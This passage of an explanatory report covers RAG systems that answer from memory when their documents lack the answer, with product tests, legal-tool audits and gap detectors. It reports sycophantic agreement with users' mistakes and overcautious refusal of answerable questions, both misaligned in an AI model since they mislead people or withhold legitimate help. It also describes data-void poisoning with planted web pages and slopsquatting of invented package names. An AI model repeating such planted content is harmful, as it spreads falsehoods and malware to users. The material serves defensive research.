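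Another of their results also suggests that bad records are only part of the problem. On HaluMem, which tests whether memory systems make things up, their own system stored much more accurate records than its competitors (89.5% against 61.9% for the next best). But it still invented answers to 16.3% of questions, compared with 15.2% to 30.0% for the competitors. The comparison is rough because their system ran on a weaker language model. In a separate test on long conversations, retrieving more records improved average accuracy but made their system worse at declining questions whose answers weren't in the conversations. Thakur and colleagues found the same trade-off with wiki passages.

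## How often do real products do this, and with what harm?

Most of the rates given so far come from systems that researchers built for a test. The exception is Do Rosario and colleagues' comparison of products from Google, OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai. They also recorded how often the products' answers from memory were wrong, so their results include all three factors in the risk formula.

### Three commercial products

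The researchers took 1,000 short factual questions from a public test set, SimpleQA-Verified, and collected one web page for each. They loaded the same pages into every product and, in August 2026, asked each question three times. For 18 questions, neither the page collected for the question nor any other page in the collection stated the answer. The researchers kept these near-miss pages and counted any answer to the 18 questions as a grounding violation, even if it was true.

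Google's product answered nearly all of these uncovered questions, while the other two usually declined. The table also shows how many of the answers were right.

| Product | Answers to uncovered questions | Of these, right | Of these, wrong | Right, all questions | Declined, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 53 of 54 | 33 | 20 | 96.8% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | 12 of 54 | 6 | 6 | 94.8% | 3.3% |
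| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 | 6 | 3 | 86.6% | 11.1% |

When the products did answer, they were almost equally accurate, at 97.0% to 98.0%. Google's product answered the largest share of all questions correctly, but nearly half of its lead over OpenAI's came from correct answers to the 18 uncovered questions. When the researchers deducted points for wrong and unsupported answers, OpenAI's product came first at every penalty they tried, from one point to nine. Google's fell from second place to third as the penalty rose.

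CustomGPT.ai's cautious product declined to answer 289 times when the documents contained the answer, and in 258 of those cases it listed no sources. The researchers conclude that it declines when its search finds nothing. That is plausible, but the missing sources don't prove it, because a refusal has nothing to cite even when the search finds something.

Answers with sources attached could still be wrong. On questions that the documents covered, CustomGPT.ai's product gave 64 wrong answers and Google's gave 70, nearly all with retrieved sources.

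The researchers work at CustomGPT.ai, which gives them a conflict of interest, although its product did not come first and they have published their logs. The test had only 18 questions, and asking each one three times doesn't make 54 independent tests, but the gap between Google's product and the other two is far too large to be chance. The prompts also differed, since CustomGPT.ai's product ran without the instruction to decline. Google's product used a Flash model because the researchers' account limited access to the larger Pro model.

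### From unsupported answers to false ones

Google's product was wrong in 20 of its 53 answers to uncovered questions, or about 38%. With 1.8% of questions uncovered, the risk formula gives:

**0.018 × 0.981 × 0.377 ≈ 0.7%**

The table does the same for the other two products and shows what would happen if the documents failed to cover 20% of questions. The error rates for OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai are very rough because they are based on only 12 and 9 answers, respectively.

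| Product | Answers anyway | Wrong when it does | False answers, 1.8% uncovered | False answers, 20% uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 98.1% | 38% | 0.7% | 7.4% |
| OpenAI | 22.2% | 50% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 16.7% | 33% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

A rate of 0.7% is low, but those 20 answers came from fewer than one question in fifty and made up more than a fifth of the 90 wrong answers Google's product gave in the whole test.

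Many companies' documents probably lack answers to more than 1.8% of users' questions. The researchers looked for a page to match each question, whereas a company usually assembles its documents before it knows what users will ask. The 1.8% also excludes questions for which the search missed an answer that was in the collection. If the figure were 20%, a product that behaved like Google's would give about 740 false answers for every 10,000 questions.

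That figure is based on the assumption that the model's memory is as good on the additional questions as on the original 18. This is doubtful for rare topics and even more so for private ones. If memory were always wrong, the same product would give false answers to nearly 20% of all questions. Although they did not test private documents, Do Rosario and colleagues expect products like these to confidently invent answers when searching contracts or medical records.

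### Legal research tools

Lawyers were among the first professionals to be offered RAG products, and the vendors made strong claims. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested its Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools with 202 legal questions between March and May 2024. The results are now dated, and LexisNexis has since released a new version.

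The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. This is stricter than a groundedness check, because citing an overruled case also counted. By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about one question in six, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on one in three.

The researchers then compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had listed, to work out what had gone wrong. The table shows how many hallucinations each cause contributed to.

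| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Law that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying the first row by the overall rates suggests that failed retrieval contributed to hallucinations on roughly 6% to 8% of all questions for each tool. Westlaw's higher total came mainly from reasoning errors. In one case, it had a Supreme Court decision about fraudulent loans but reported the opposite of what the court decided.

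The 6% to 8% does not measure how often the tools answered from memory. One answer could have several causes, and the researchers could see which documents a tool had found but not which passages the model had read. In some failures, the tool misused a document that only nearly matched the question. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source that defined moral turpitude, an unrelated term.

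The researchers also asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. Lexis+ AI named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which a different judge wrote the opinion. The researchers suspect that the search matched the judge's first name to the plaintiff's surname. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error. To catch it, the lawyer would have to read the case, and doing this for every citation uses up much of the time the tool is supposed to save.

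Ask Practical Law AI had the narrowest collection, made up of articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers rather than cases and statutes. It refused to answer, or answered without citing support, on 62% of the questions. About one answer in five was both correct and properly supported. It declined more often than Lexis+ AI but was not clearly safer. Lexis+ AI hallucinated at a similar rate and answered 65% of the questions accurately.

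### Search summaries with nothing to summarise

In 2025, people discovered that they could invent a phrase, add the word "meaning" and get an explanation from AI Overviews, the written answers that Google puts above its search results. The best-known phrase was "You can't lick a badger twice". According to Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, the overview's explanation was that you can't deceive the same person a second time.

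Missing sources are a plausible cause here, since no page could explain a saying that did not exist. Android Authority, a technology news site, tried some invented phrases and found that the results page also showed no matches for the exact wording. The explanation of the badger phrase was a sensible guess at what it might mean, but the system wrongly presented the phrase as an established idiom. This is the reverse of a premise denial, because the system claimed without support that something does exist.

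Google told Android Authority that it tries to show such overviews only when it is confident enough that they will be helpful and high-quality, and that it keeps adjusting the cut-off for confidence.

A similar gap had caused a different error in May 2024, when an AI Overview seriously answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Google (2024) wrote in a blog post that practically nobody had asked this before and that few websites seriously discussed it. One of the few pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website. The overview followed that page, so its answer had a source, unlike the explanation of the badger phrase. Google then limited the use of satire and improved its detection of nonsensical questions, but AI Overviews still explained the invented idioms the following year.

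Other notorious answers had different causes. For example, Google attributes the suggestion to use glue on pizza to jokes on discussion forums. People noticed these errors because they were absurd, so the public cases give little idea of how often an overview invents something believable.

### One false page on an empty topic

Researchers call a topic with little or no reliable coverage a data void. The satire about rocks filled one by accident, but someone can also fill one on purpose. If the only page about a topic is false, a chatbot that follows its sources will repeat the falsehood. This error comes from the source rather than the model's memory, and, as with the misleading passages in laboratory tests, an instruction to decline may not prevent it.

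In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested this by publishing a page that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Gizmodo reports that Gemini and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours, while Anthropic's Claude was slower or less willing to repeat it. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) records the case in a database of AI incidents. When Gizmodo later tried the question, Google's overview replied that, based on available information, no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating.

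Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, measured how often a single page is enough to mislead a chatbot that searches the web. They made up 56 harmless claims and terms, such as "algorithmic sanctuary zones", and published one page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each one in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, and collected 504 answers.

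The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source. Of the 149 answers that used or cited its content, only 40 (26.8%) included a warning, such as a note that the claim was unverified. The other 109, or 22% of all answers, passed on the invented content without a warning. Planted pages on the least visible websites never appeared. When the topics assigned to those websites are excluded, the planted page appeared in 42.3% of answers.

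Users could do little to protect themselves. The planted page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Among answers that used the page, however, 41% included a warning when the question was sceptical, compared with 16% when it was neutral. Choosing a different chatbot made no clear difference to whether the page appeared.

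These rates apply only to people who ask about the planted subject, because every question contained the invented term or claim. The researchers did not study how an attacker would get people to ask about it. However, they used only one page per topic, and several pages that appeared to confirm each other might be more effective.

How often chatbots repeat real propaganda is disputed. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which tested four chatbots with 13 prompts about Kremlin disinformation. Of 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site, usually while treating the claim as unverified or disputed. The researchers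 criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting some answers that had identified the claim as disinformation.

The links to Pravda sites came in response to narrow prompts, often about details that mainstream media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame gaps in reliable coverage more than a deliberate campaign to influence chatbots. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, some of these failures result from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. Both explanations can be true, because a gap leaves a chatbot exposed to such sites whatever their publishers intended. The audit used only 13 prompts, so it can't establish how often ordinary users receive such answers.

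The two research groups suggest similar defences. Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines attach warnings to poorly covered topics, pass these warnings to chatbots, and work with news organisations to fill the gaps in coverage. Guerra and colleagues recommend flagging claims with thin support and restoring some of the clues that users get from an ordinary list of results, such as an odd mix of obscure sites.

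One existing defence for RAG systems is to compare independent sources, but this helps little when there is only one page. Rejecting every claim that has a single source would also remove true information about small or new subjects, so the researchers think a person may need to make some of these decisions.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build software from packages, pieces of shared code they download from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a coding model lacks the name of a suitable package, it may write a plausible name for a package that does not exist. If someone has registered harmful software under that name, a programmer who follows the suggestion will install it. Security researchers call registering harmful software under such names slopsquatting.

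In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming prompts each and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the models' package references were to packages that did not exist at the time of the answer. An earlier study using the same prompts on 2024 models found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, invented names about as often as the others, while the commercial models had improved little on the best of 2024.

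The models had no search tool, so the errors came from model memory. Churilov says retrieval could eliminate them but did not test this. All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a harmful package with one of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, within six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, but others may be harmless because researchers and defenders also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware. Churilov did not measure how many programmers install such packages.

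Churilov's list of names that all five models had invented was public by mistake for six months, which gave some evidence about whether publishing the names leads more people to register them. People registered these names no more often than the unpublished ones, but the groups were so small that the comparison could have missed an increase of less than about tenfold.

Registries can block risky names in advance. After Churilov disclosed more than 100 Python names to PyPI, its security team reported that 41 of them could still be registered under existing bans and naming rules. *PackMonitor* (2026) instead monitors package names while the model writes, so that the model can't produce one that doesn't exist.

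Checking that a package exists is not enough, because an attacker can register a name that a model invented. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Their detector therefore has a second step, a classifier that judges a registered package by its name and PyPI record.

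## Can the gap be detected before the system answers?

Before the generator runs, a RAG system has the question, the retrieved passages and their similarity scores. If a check on these shows that the passages lack the answer, the system can decline or search again instead of generating an unsupported answer. The checks that need the least computation use only the scores, while more demanding ones run a model to read the passages.

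### Similarity cut-offs

The simplest check compares the top passage's similarity score with a fixed minimum. It takes almost no time because the search has already calculated the score.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested this with 950 Wikipedia passages and a chatbot that ran entirely on a Raspberry Pi 5, a very small computer. Of their 300 questions, 100 were answerable, 100 were about articles left out of the collection, and 100 were near-miss questions from a reading test called SQuAD 2.0, written so that a particular passage seems to answer them but doesn't. The table shows the top passage's average score for each type of question, and how often a cut-off of about 0.50 rejected that type.

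| Type of question | Average top score | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 0.60 | 9% |
| Near-miss | 0.56 | 28% |
| Off-topic | 0.44 | 88% |

Suppose the Minecraft system's scores matched these averages. A question about how much protection diamond horse armor gives would have a top score of 0.60. The question about copper horse armor would score 0.56, because the collection has passages on other kinds of horse armor, and a question about the World Cup would score 0.44. A cut-off of 0.50 would stop only the World Cup question.

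Raising the cut-off to 0.58 would also stop the copper question, but it would reject many answerable questions too. If the scores for each type of question follow a bell curve with the spread that the researchers measured, this cut-off would reject about 60% of near-miss questions and 39% of answerable ones.

AUROC is a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The top score had an AUROC of 0.97 when the unanswerable questions were off-topic and 0.68 when they were near-misses.

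A cut-off catches the questions that models already handle best without it. The three small models in this test declined to answer 91% to 99% of the off-topic questions without a cut-off, but only 47% to 71% of the near-misses. Adding the cut-off to the system's other checks raised abstention on near-misses by 3 to 7 percentage points and lowered the share of correct answers by 2 to 8 points.

Recognising a gap is easier when the documents contain nothing close to the question. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) tested an assistant that searches a user's past conversations. The test had 50 fictional users and 12 questions about each, half of them about things the user had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. The assistant recognised that the information was missing for 99.0% of the questions about unmentioned things.

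This assistant relied on the model's judgement rather than a numerical cut-off. Its prompt told the model to reply "no, we have not discussed that" if the retrieved text was not relevant. When Deng gave the same instruction to a version that had learned the conversations in its weights and did no search, it recognised only 53.3% of the absent facts. Having text to check seems to help a great deal. But the assistant with search recalled only 35.3% of the facts that users had mentioned, compared with 70.7% for the other version, so part of its success may come from replying "no" too often.

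### Using more of the scores

A successful search often has one passage that stands out, while a failed one may return many passages with similar scores. Two searches with the same top score can therefore differ in how quickly the scores fall further down the list. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, measured this with the gap between the first and the 25th passage:

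gap = s₁ − s₂₅

Researchers compared the gap with the top score across 11 retrievers and 28 datasets. On the 12 datasets that require logical reasoning, the top score's AUROC was between 0.520 and 0.611, little better than chance. Using the gap raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 for embedding retrievers, without extra computation.

This signal is still weak. When a system answered only the half of the questions with the largest gaps, 68.8% of its answers were correct, compared with 63.5% when it answered all of them. Holdcroft and colleagues also counted a search as successful if it found at least one relevant document, though one may not be enough.

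Bacellar (2026), in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, set a stricter standard, counting a search as successful only if it found every passage needed. The method combines up to nine measurements, including the top score, the gap between the first two passages and the number of words in the question:

P(search succeeded) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉ + b)

The x values are the measurements, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. The weights w and the constant b come from past searches with known outcomes. The calculation takes less than a millisecond.

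On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need facts from several passages, 39.5% of searches missed at least one needed passage. For the half of the questions with the highest estimated probability of success, the figure was 20.6%. On another dataset, question length alone predicted success as well as the full formula did. The reason may lie more in how people wrote the questions than in the search, so a designer would need to refit the formula's weights on real users' questions.

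### Choosing a cut-off

A similarity score of 0.50 has no fixed meaning, so designers have to choose a cut-off using example questions whose outcome they know. They then test it on different questions. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the cut-off that comes with a statistical guarantee. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis applied it in three steps:

1. They set aside n answerable questions and recorded the top score for each.
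2. They chose α, the largest share of answerable questions they were willing to reject, which was 10%.
3. They sorted the scores from lowest to highest and used the one in position α(n + 1), rounded down, as the cut-off.

With 50 questions, α(n + 1) is 5.1, so the cut-off is the fifth-lowest score. If a new answerable question comes from the same source as these 50, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The system rejects the question only if its score is in one of the lowest five places, so the probability of rejection is 5/51, or 9.8%.

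This guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of example questions. Across 2,000 random splits of the data, the cut-offs kept 91% of answerable questions on average, but in the worst 2.5% of splits they kept 77% or fewer. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many unanswerable questions get through, and in this test 72% of the near-misses did.

*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) applies the same idea to single passages. Its method labels a passage as trusted when the retrieval score passes a cut-off calibrated to an error rate that the user chooses.

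A designer may care more about the failure rate among the questions the system accepts. Bacellar tested the obvious way to control this rate, which is to try different cut-offs on past questions and take the lowest one that meets the target. Cut-offs chosen this way missed the target on new questions in 56% to 67% of random splits.

Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 20%, and a cut-off accepts 100 past questions, of which 20 are failures. The cut-off just meets the target on these questions, but the true failure rate could be as high as about 28%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Bacellar therefore accepts a cut-off only if this kind of upper limit is within the target. The system then meets its target with the stated confidence but answers fewer questions. If no cut-off qualifies, it declines every question.

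These guarantees hold only if new questions resemble the ones used for calibration. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, took a method that picks out passages supporting or contradicting a claim and calibrated it to include at least one correct passage at a chosen rate. When they applied it to claims from a different dataset, the actual rate fell as much as 12.7 percentage points below the target. A company could have the same problem after launching a product, when users ask new questions and the documents are most likely to be out of date.

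Their guarantee also applies only when the search has found a correct passage. It therefore can't reveal that the search has failed.

### Grading passages for relevance

A more expensive check uses a model to read the passages. In an early example, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained a language model with 770 million parameters to grade passages. It reads the question with one passage at a time and gives a score from −1 to 1. Two cut-offs then sort the search into one of three categories. The values here are the ones for PopQA, the test of rare subjects:

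- **Correct:** At least one passage scores above 0.59. The system keeps the passages and removes irrelevant sentences.
- **Incorrect:** Every passage scores below −0.99. The system discards them and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous:** Anything in between. The system uses both the passages and the web.

On PopQA, this evaluator judged the search results correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% to 64.7% for ChatGPT, depending on the prompt. Adding the evaluator and the steps that follow it raised the average running time per question from 0.363 to 0.512 seconds, not counting the search.

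The evaluator's weakness probably comes from its training. The researchers took their examples of good passages from the Wikipedia page on each question's subject, and acknowledged that these passages were not always fully relevant. A model trained this way can learn to recognise a page on the right subject without checking whether it contains the fact the user wants.

Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found signs of this by estimating how much each word contributed to the evaluator's score. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score when the passage was his Wikipedia article and lowered it when the passage was about mitochondria. The analysis covered only nine examples, but the evaluator's results on larger sets of questions fit the same explanation. It rated 88.3%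 of science questions, which rarely contain a person's name, as ambiguous. For 40 questions about religion, its most common rating was "correct", yet the system answered only 5.0% of them correctly. Yalavarthi suggests that those passages were on the right topic but lacked the answer.

### Asking whether the passages are sufficient

Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge directly whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question. They gave it the question, all the retrieved text, a definition of sufficient context and one worked example. They then compared its judgments with their own labels on 115 difficult cases, many of which contained text closely related to the question but not the answer.

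The table compares this sufficiency rater with four alternatives. The error counts follow from the published rates, which imply 53 insufficient and 62 sufficient cases.

| Method | Needs the correct answer? | Accuracy | Insufficient cases passed | Sufficient cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with an example | No | 93.0% | 4 | 4 |
| FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter rater | No | 87.8% | 10 | 4 |
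| Gemini 1.5 Pro without an example | No | 87.0% | 7 | 8 |
| Model that checks whether the text implies the answer | Yes | 82.6% | 3 | 17 |
| Search for the answer's wording in the text | Yes | 80.9% | 7 | 15 |

The last two methods need the correct answer, so they can't run on a live question. FLAMe costs less to run than Gemini but can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the researchers gave it one chunk at a time and counted the whole context as sufficient if any chunk was. This could miss answers that depend on facts from several chunks.

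With only 115 cases, the 93% figure could be off by several percentage points in either direction. The rater also takes a lot of compute, because a large model has to read all the passages before the generator reads them again. Joren and colleagues used it mainly to analyse datasets, and switched to FLAMe, which needs less compute, as a signal for deciding whether to answer.

### RINSE, a cheaper sufficiency check

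A separate check may be needed because models don't reliably decline to answer when told to. Chen and colleagues instructed 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Across 300 such cases, the share that models still answered ranged from 40.0% for Phi-4 to 99.3% for SmolLM2, which has only 135 million parameters. Models also refused up to 29.7% of 300 cases in which the documents did contain the answer.

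The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to frontier models. Setiawan's small models, which had to choose explicitly between answering and abstaining, rarely answered when evidence was missing.

Chen and colleagues then built RINSE, short for "Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence", which judges sufficiency without generating an answer. It combines scores from three small models, which the researchers call readers:

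- **Content coverage** checks whether the passages address every part of the question. It cuts the question into short overlapping pieces and finds the best match for each piece in any one source, using both shared words and a model that scores relevance.
- **Answer span** looks for text that could be an answer. A model trained to extract answers compares its best candidate in each passage with the option "no answer", and the reader keeps the largest difference.
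- **Cross-passage evidence** deals with answers that depend on several passages. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads the question with the five most relevant passages. The reader then measures how closely the model's internal state resembles its state on sufficient examples as opposed to insufficient ones.

The raw scores have different scales and tend to rise with the number of passages, so RINSE adjusts them before adding them up:

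**score = sum over the readers of (h − c(n) − m) / d**

Here h is a reader's raw score, c(n) is the correction for having n passages, and m and d are the average and spread of the corrected scores in the training data. Each reader has equal weight.

Suppose a user asks when the director of *Parasite* was born, and the passages name him and mention an award the film won in 2019. The adjusted scores might be −1.4 for coverage, because the passages don't mention his birth; +0.5 for answer span, because 2019 could answer a "when" question; and −0.9 for cross-passage evidence. The total is −1.8. A passage giving his birth year would raise all three scores, perhaps to a total of +2.5. The designer chooses the total below which the system declines to answer.

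The researchers tested RINSE on pairs of examples from six datasets, each pair containing one sufficient and one insufficient example. The score in the table is the share of pairs in which a method ranked the sufficient example higher, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance. Self-RAG is another system that uses a model to grade passages for relevance.

| Method | Average score | Score on its weakest dataset | Median time |
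|---|---|---|---|
| RINSE | 0.837 | 0.684 | 36.5 ms |
| GPT-6 Luna with the sufficiency rater's prompt | 0.784 | 0.676 | One call to an outside service |
| Self-RAG's grader | 0.746 | 0.644 | 44.3 ms |
| Corrective RAG's evaluator | 0.632 | 0.549 | 39.4 ms |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model with the sufficiency rater's prompt | 0.540 | 0.514 | 5,566 ms |

RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna, a frontier model from OpenAI, is partly due to the scoring. GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so it gave both items the same verdict in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. On pairs of results from two real search methods, the two systems scored almost the same (0.813 for RINSE and 0.800 for GPT-6 Luna). On the near-miss questions in SQuAD 2.0, GPT-6 Luna was clearly better (0.799 against 0.684). RINSE's main advantage is therefore its cost, since it runs on a single graphics processor, although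 about one case in twenty takes more than 600 ms.

RINSE also does worse with long lists of passages. In a separate run, adding 20 passages from other questions to both sides of each pair lowered its average score from 0.847 to 0.804.

Ranking pairs correctly is easier than making decisions with a single cut-off. When Chen and colleagues placed RINSE in front of the 12 generators, the generators answered an average of 51.1% of the insufficient cases, down from 63.6%. They also answered fewer of the sufficient cases, 78.3% compared with 86.1% before.

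Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the search fails. Suppose the passages are insufficient for 200 out of 1,000 questions. At these rates, RINSE would prevent 25 unsupported answers and block about 62 answers to questions that the passages cover. If the passages were insufficient for half the questions, it would prevent about 62 unsupported answers and block 39 answers to questions that the passages cover.

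### Tests that are too easy

Chen and colleagues also showed that a test can easily exaggerate a detector's ability. One way to create insufficient examples is to pair a passage with an unrelated question. On SQuAD 2.0, counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage then separates sufficient from insufficient examples almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993. When the unanswerable questions are ones that people wrote about the passage, the same count scores only 0.573.

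Other shortcuts can be less obvious. In one dataset, sufficient examples usually had more passages, so counting the passages scored 0.891. In HotpotQA, the researchers made examples insufficient by replacing a needed passage with one that usually shared few words with the question. A crude rule based on the passage with the weakest word match scored 0.941, higher than RINSE's 0.853.

RINSE may benefit from these shortcuts too. On HotpotQA pairs where the crude rule gave a tie, RINSE scored 0.776. In the dataset where the number of passages revealed the answer, its score fell from 0.926 to 0.773 when both sides had equal numbers, about the same as GPT-6 Luna's 0.774. Pairs without shortcuts may also be harder for other reasons, but 0.837 probably overstates how well RINSE judges sufficiency.

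Claims about similarity cut-offs have the same problem. A vendor that tests its product with off-topic questions could report a figure like 0.97, while near-miss questions about the same documents might give 0.68. A company choosing a detector would learn more by removing passages from its own collection and asking questions that only those passages answer.

### False passages and facts in memory

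Even a perfect sufficiency check would accept a false passage if it supported a definite answer. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested their similarity cut-off against deliberately false passages. For each of 30 questions that a small model had answered correctly, they added five passages that restated the question and gave a wrong answer.

Repeating the question made the false passages look especially relevant. The average top score rose to 0.80, compared with 0.60 for ordinary answerable questions, so the cut-off gave no protection. The model answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It repeated the false answer 14 times and abstained 15 times.

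These checks also can't detect whether the generator has the answer in memory, because they use only the question and the search results. This limitation matters only if the designer accepts correct answers from memory. In Yalavarthi's reproduction of Corrective RAG, the generator answered from memory when the evaluator rejected every passage. It got 73% of questions about countries right and 55% of those about sports, but none of those about authors, composers or directors. The evaluator had given all of these searches the same rating, so separating the questions the generator can answer from those it can't would also require an estimate of the generator's confidence.

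## Can an answer from memory be detected once it is written?

Once the generator has written an answer, a system can compare it with the passages, ask the model the same question several more times, or examine the calculations inside the model. Some of these methods detect grounding violations, and others detect factual hallucinations.

### Checking the answer against the passages

A groundedness check tests whether the retrieved passages support each claim in an answer. A program first splits the answer into short factual claims, because the passages may support only part of a sentence. A model then judges whether the passages entail each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passages are.

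Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split answers with fixed rules and had a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters judge each claim against the source text. They turned the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" into a score:

**P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))**

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.1 and "No" has 0.7, the score is 0.125. Their system flags any claim that scores below 0.5.

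Suppose a model reads the Minecraft passages and replies that copper horse armor gives 8 points of protection. A groundedness check should flag this claim because no passage gives a figure for copper. It should also flag the correct figure, 4, for the same reason.

A claim can be true even if the retrieved passages don't support it. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) had four small models write long answers to 76 questions, then labelled each claim by whether it was true and whether the passages supported it. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the passages did not support 62.6% of the claims, but only 5.8% of all claims were false, so at most about 9% of the unsupported claims were false. The prompt had told the models to take half their claims from their own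 knowledge, so an ordinary RAG system should produce fewer unsupported claims.

AlignScore, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another, had an AUROC of 0.856 for separating supported claims from unsupported ones. Among the unsupported claims, its AUROC for separating true from false was 0.477, which is no better than chance.

A passage can also support only part of a claim. According to the passage in one example, most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days, and the model's answer included the claim that this is the best time to harvest them. The claim had an AlignScore of 0.61, because the period is in the passage but nothing there identifies it as the best time.

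### Results on RAGTruth

Most of these methods have been tested on RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 responses from six older models. People marked the words in each response that the source text did not support. *RAGTruth* (2024) introduced the collection, and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still uses it. Shen (2026) counted unsupported content in 4.4% of GPT-4's answers and 51.2% of Llama 2 7B's on the question-answering part (*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*).

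Mulakkayala and colleagues trained Llama 2 models to read a source and a response and report any unsupported content. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that did contain unsupported content) and recall (the share of responses with unsupported content that the model flagged). The 13-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 78.8% and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 74.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. These averages leave out one in five training runs at each size, which produced no usable output.

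The best run flagged 916 of 2,700 responses. People had marked nothing in 176 of those, and the detector missed 203 responses that did contain marked text. The Qwen model then checked the individual claims in the flagged responses. It caught 85.8% of the unsupported claims, but only 40.1% of the claims it flagged overlapped with text that people had marked. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 raised that share only to 46.4%.

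RAGTruth is a weak test of what happens after a failed search because only 5,767 of its responses, about a third, answer questions. The rest summarise news articles or turn data into text, and for those tasks the prompt already supplies the material. Its labels separate text that conflicts with the source from baseless information, which is content added without support, and classify each as evident or subtle.

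When a model falls back on memory, it produces baseless information. In one of Shen's examples, Llama 2 13B answered a question about a message on a Tizen device by mentioning a SIM card, which appeared nowhere in the passages. But a model can also add a baseless detail when the passages fully answer the question, and none of the four labels records whether they did. An F1 of 79% on RAGTruth therefore doesn't show how many answers from memory a detector would catch when the evidence is missing.

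### Repairing a flagged answer

Mulakkayala and colleagues also compared three ways to repair the 916 flagged responses. In one response, a claim gave a woman's arrest date and the prison term she could face, but the source supported only the prison term. The system could delete the whole claim, replace it with the closest text from the source, or have a model rewrite it without the date. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system used a simpler repair instead.

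Three language models then judged whether the repaired responses still contained unsupported content. The table shows the share that each judged to contain some.

| Repair | Claims kept | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

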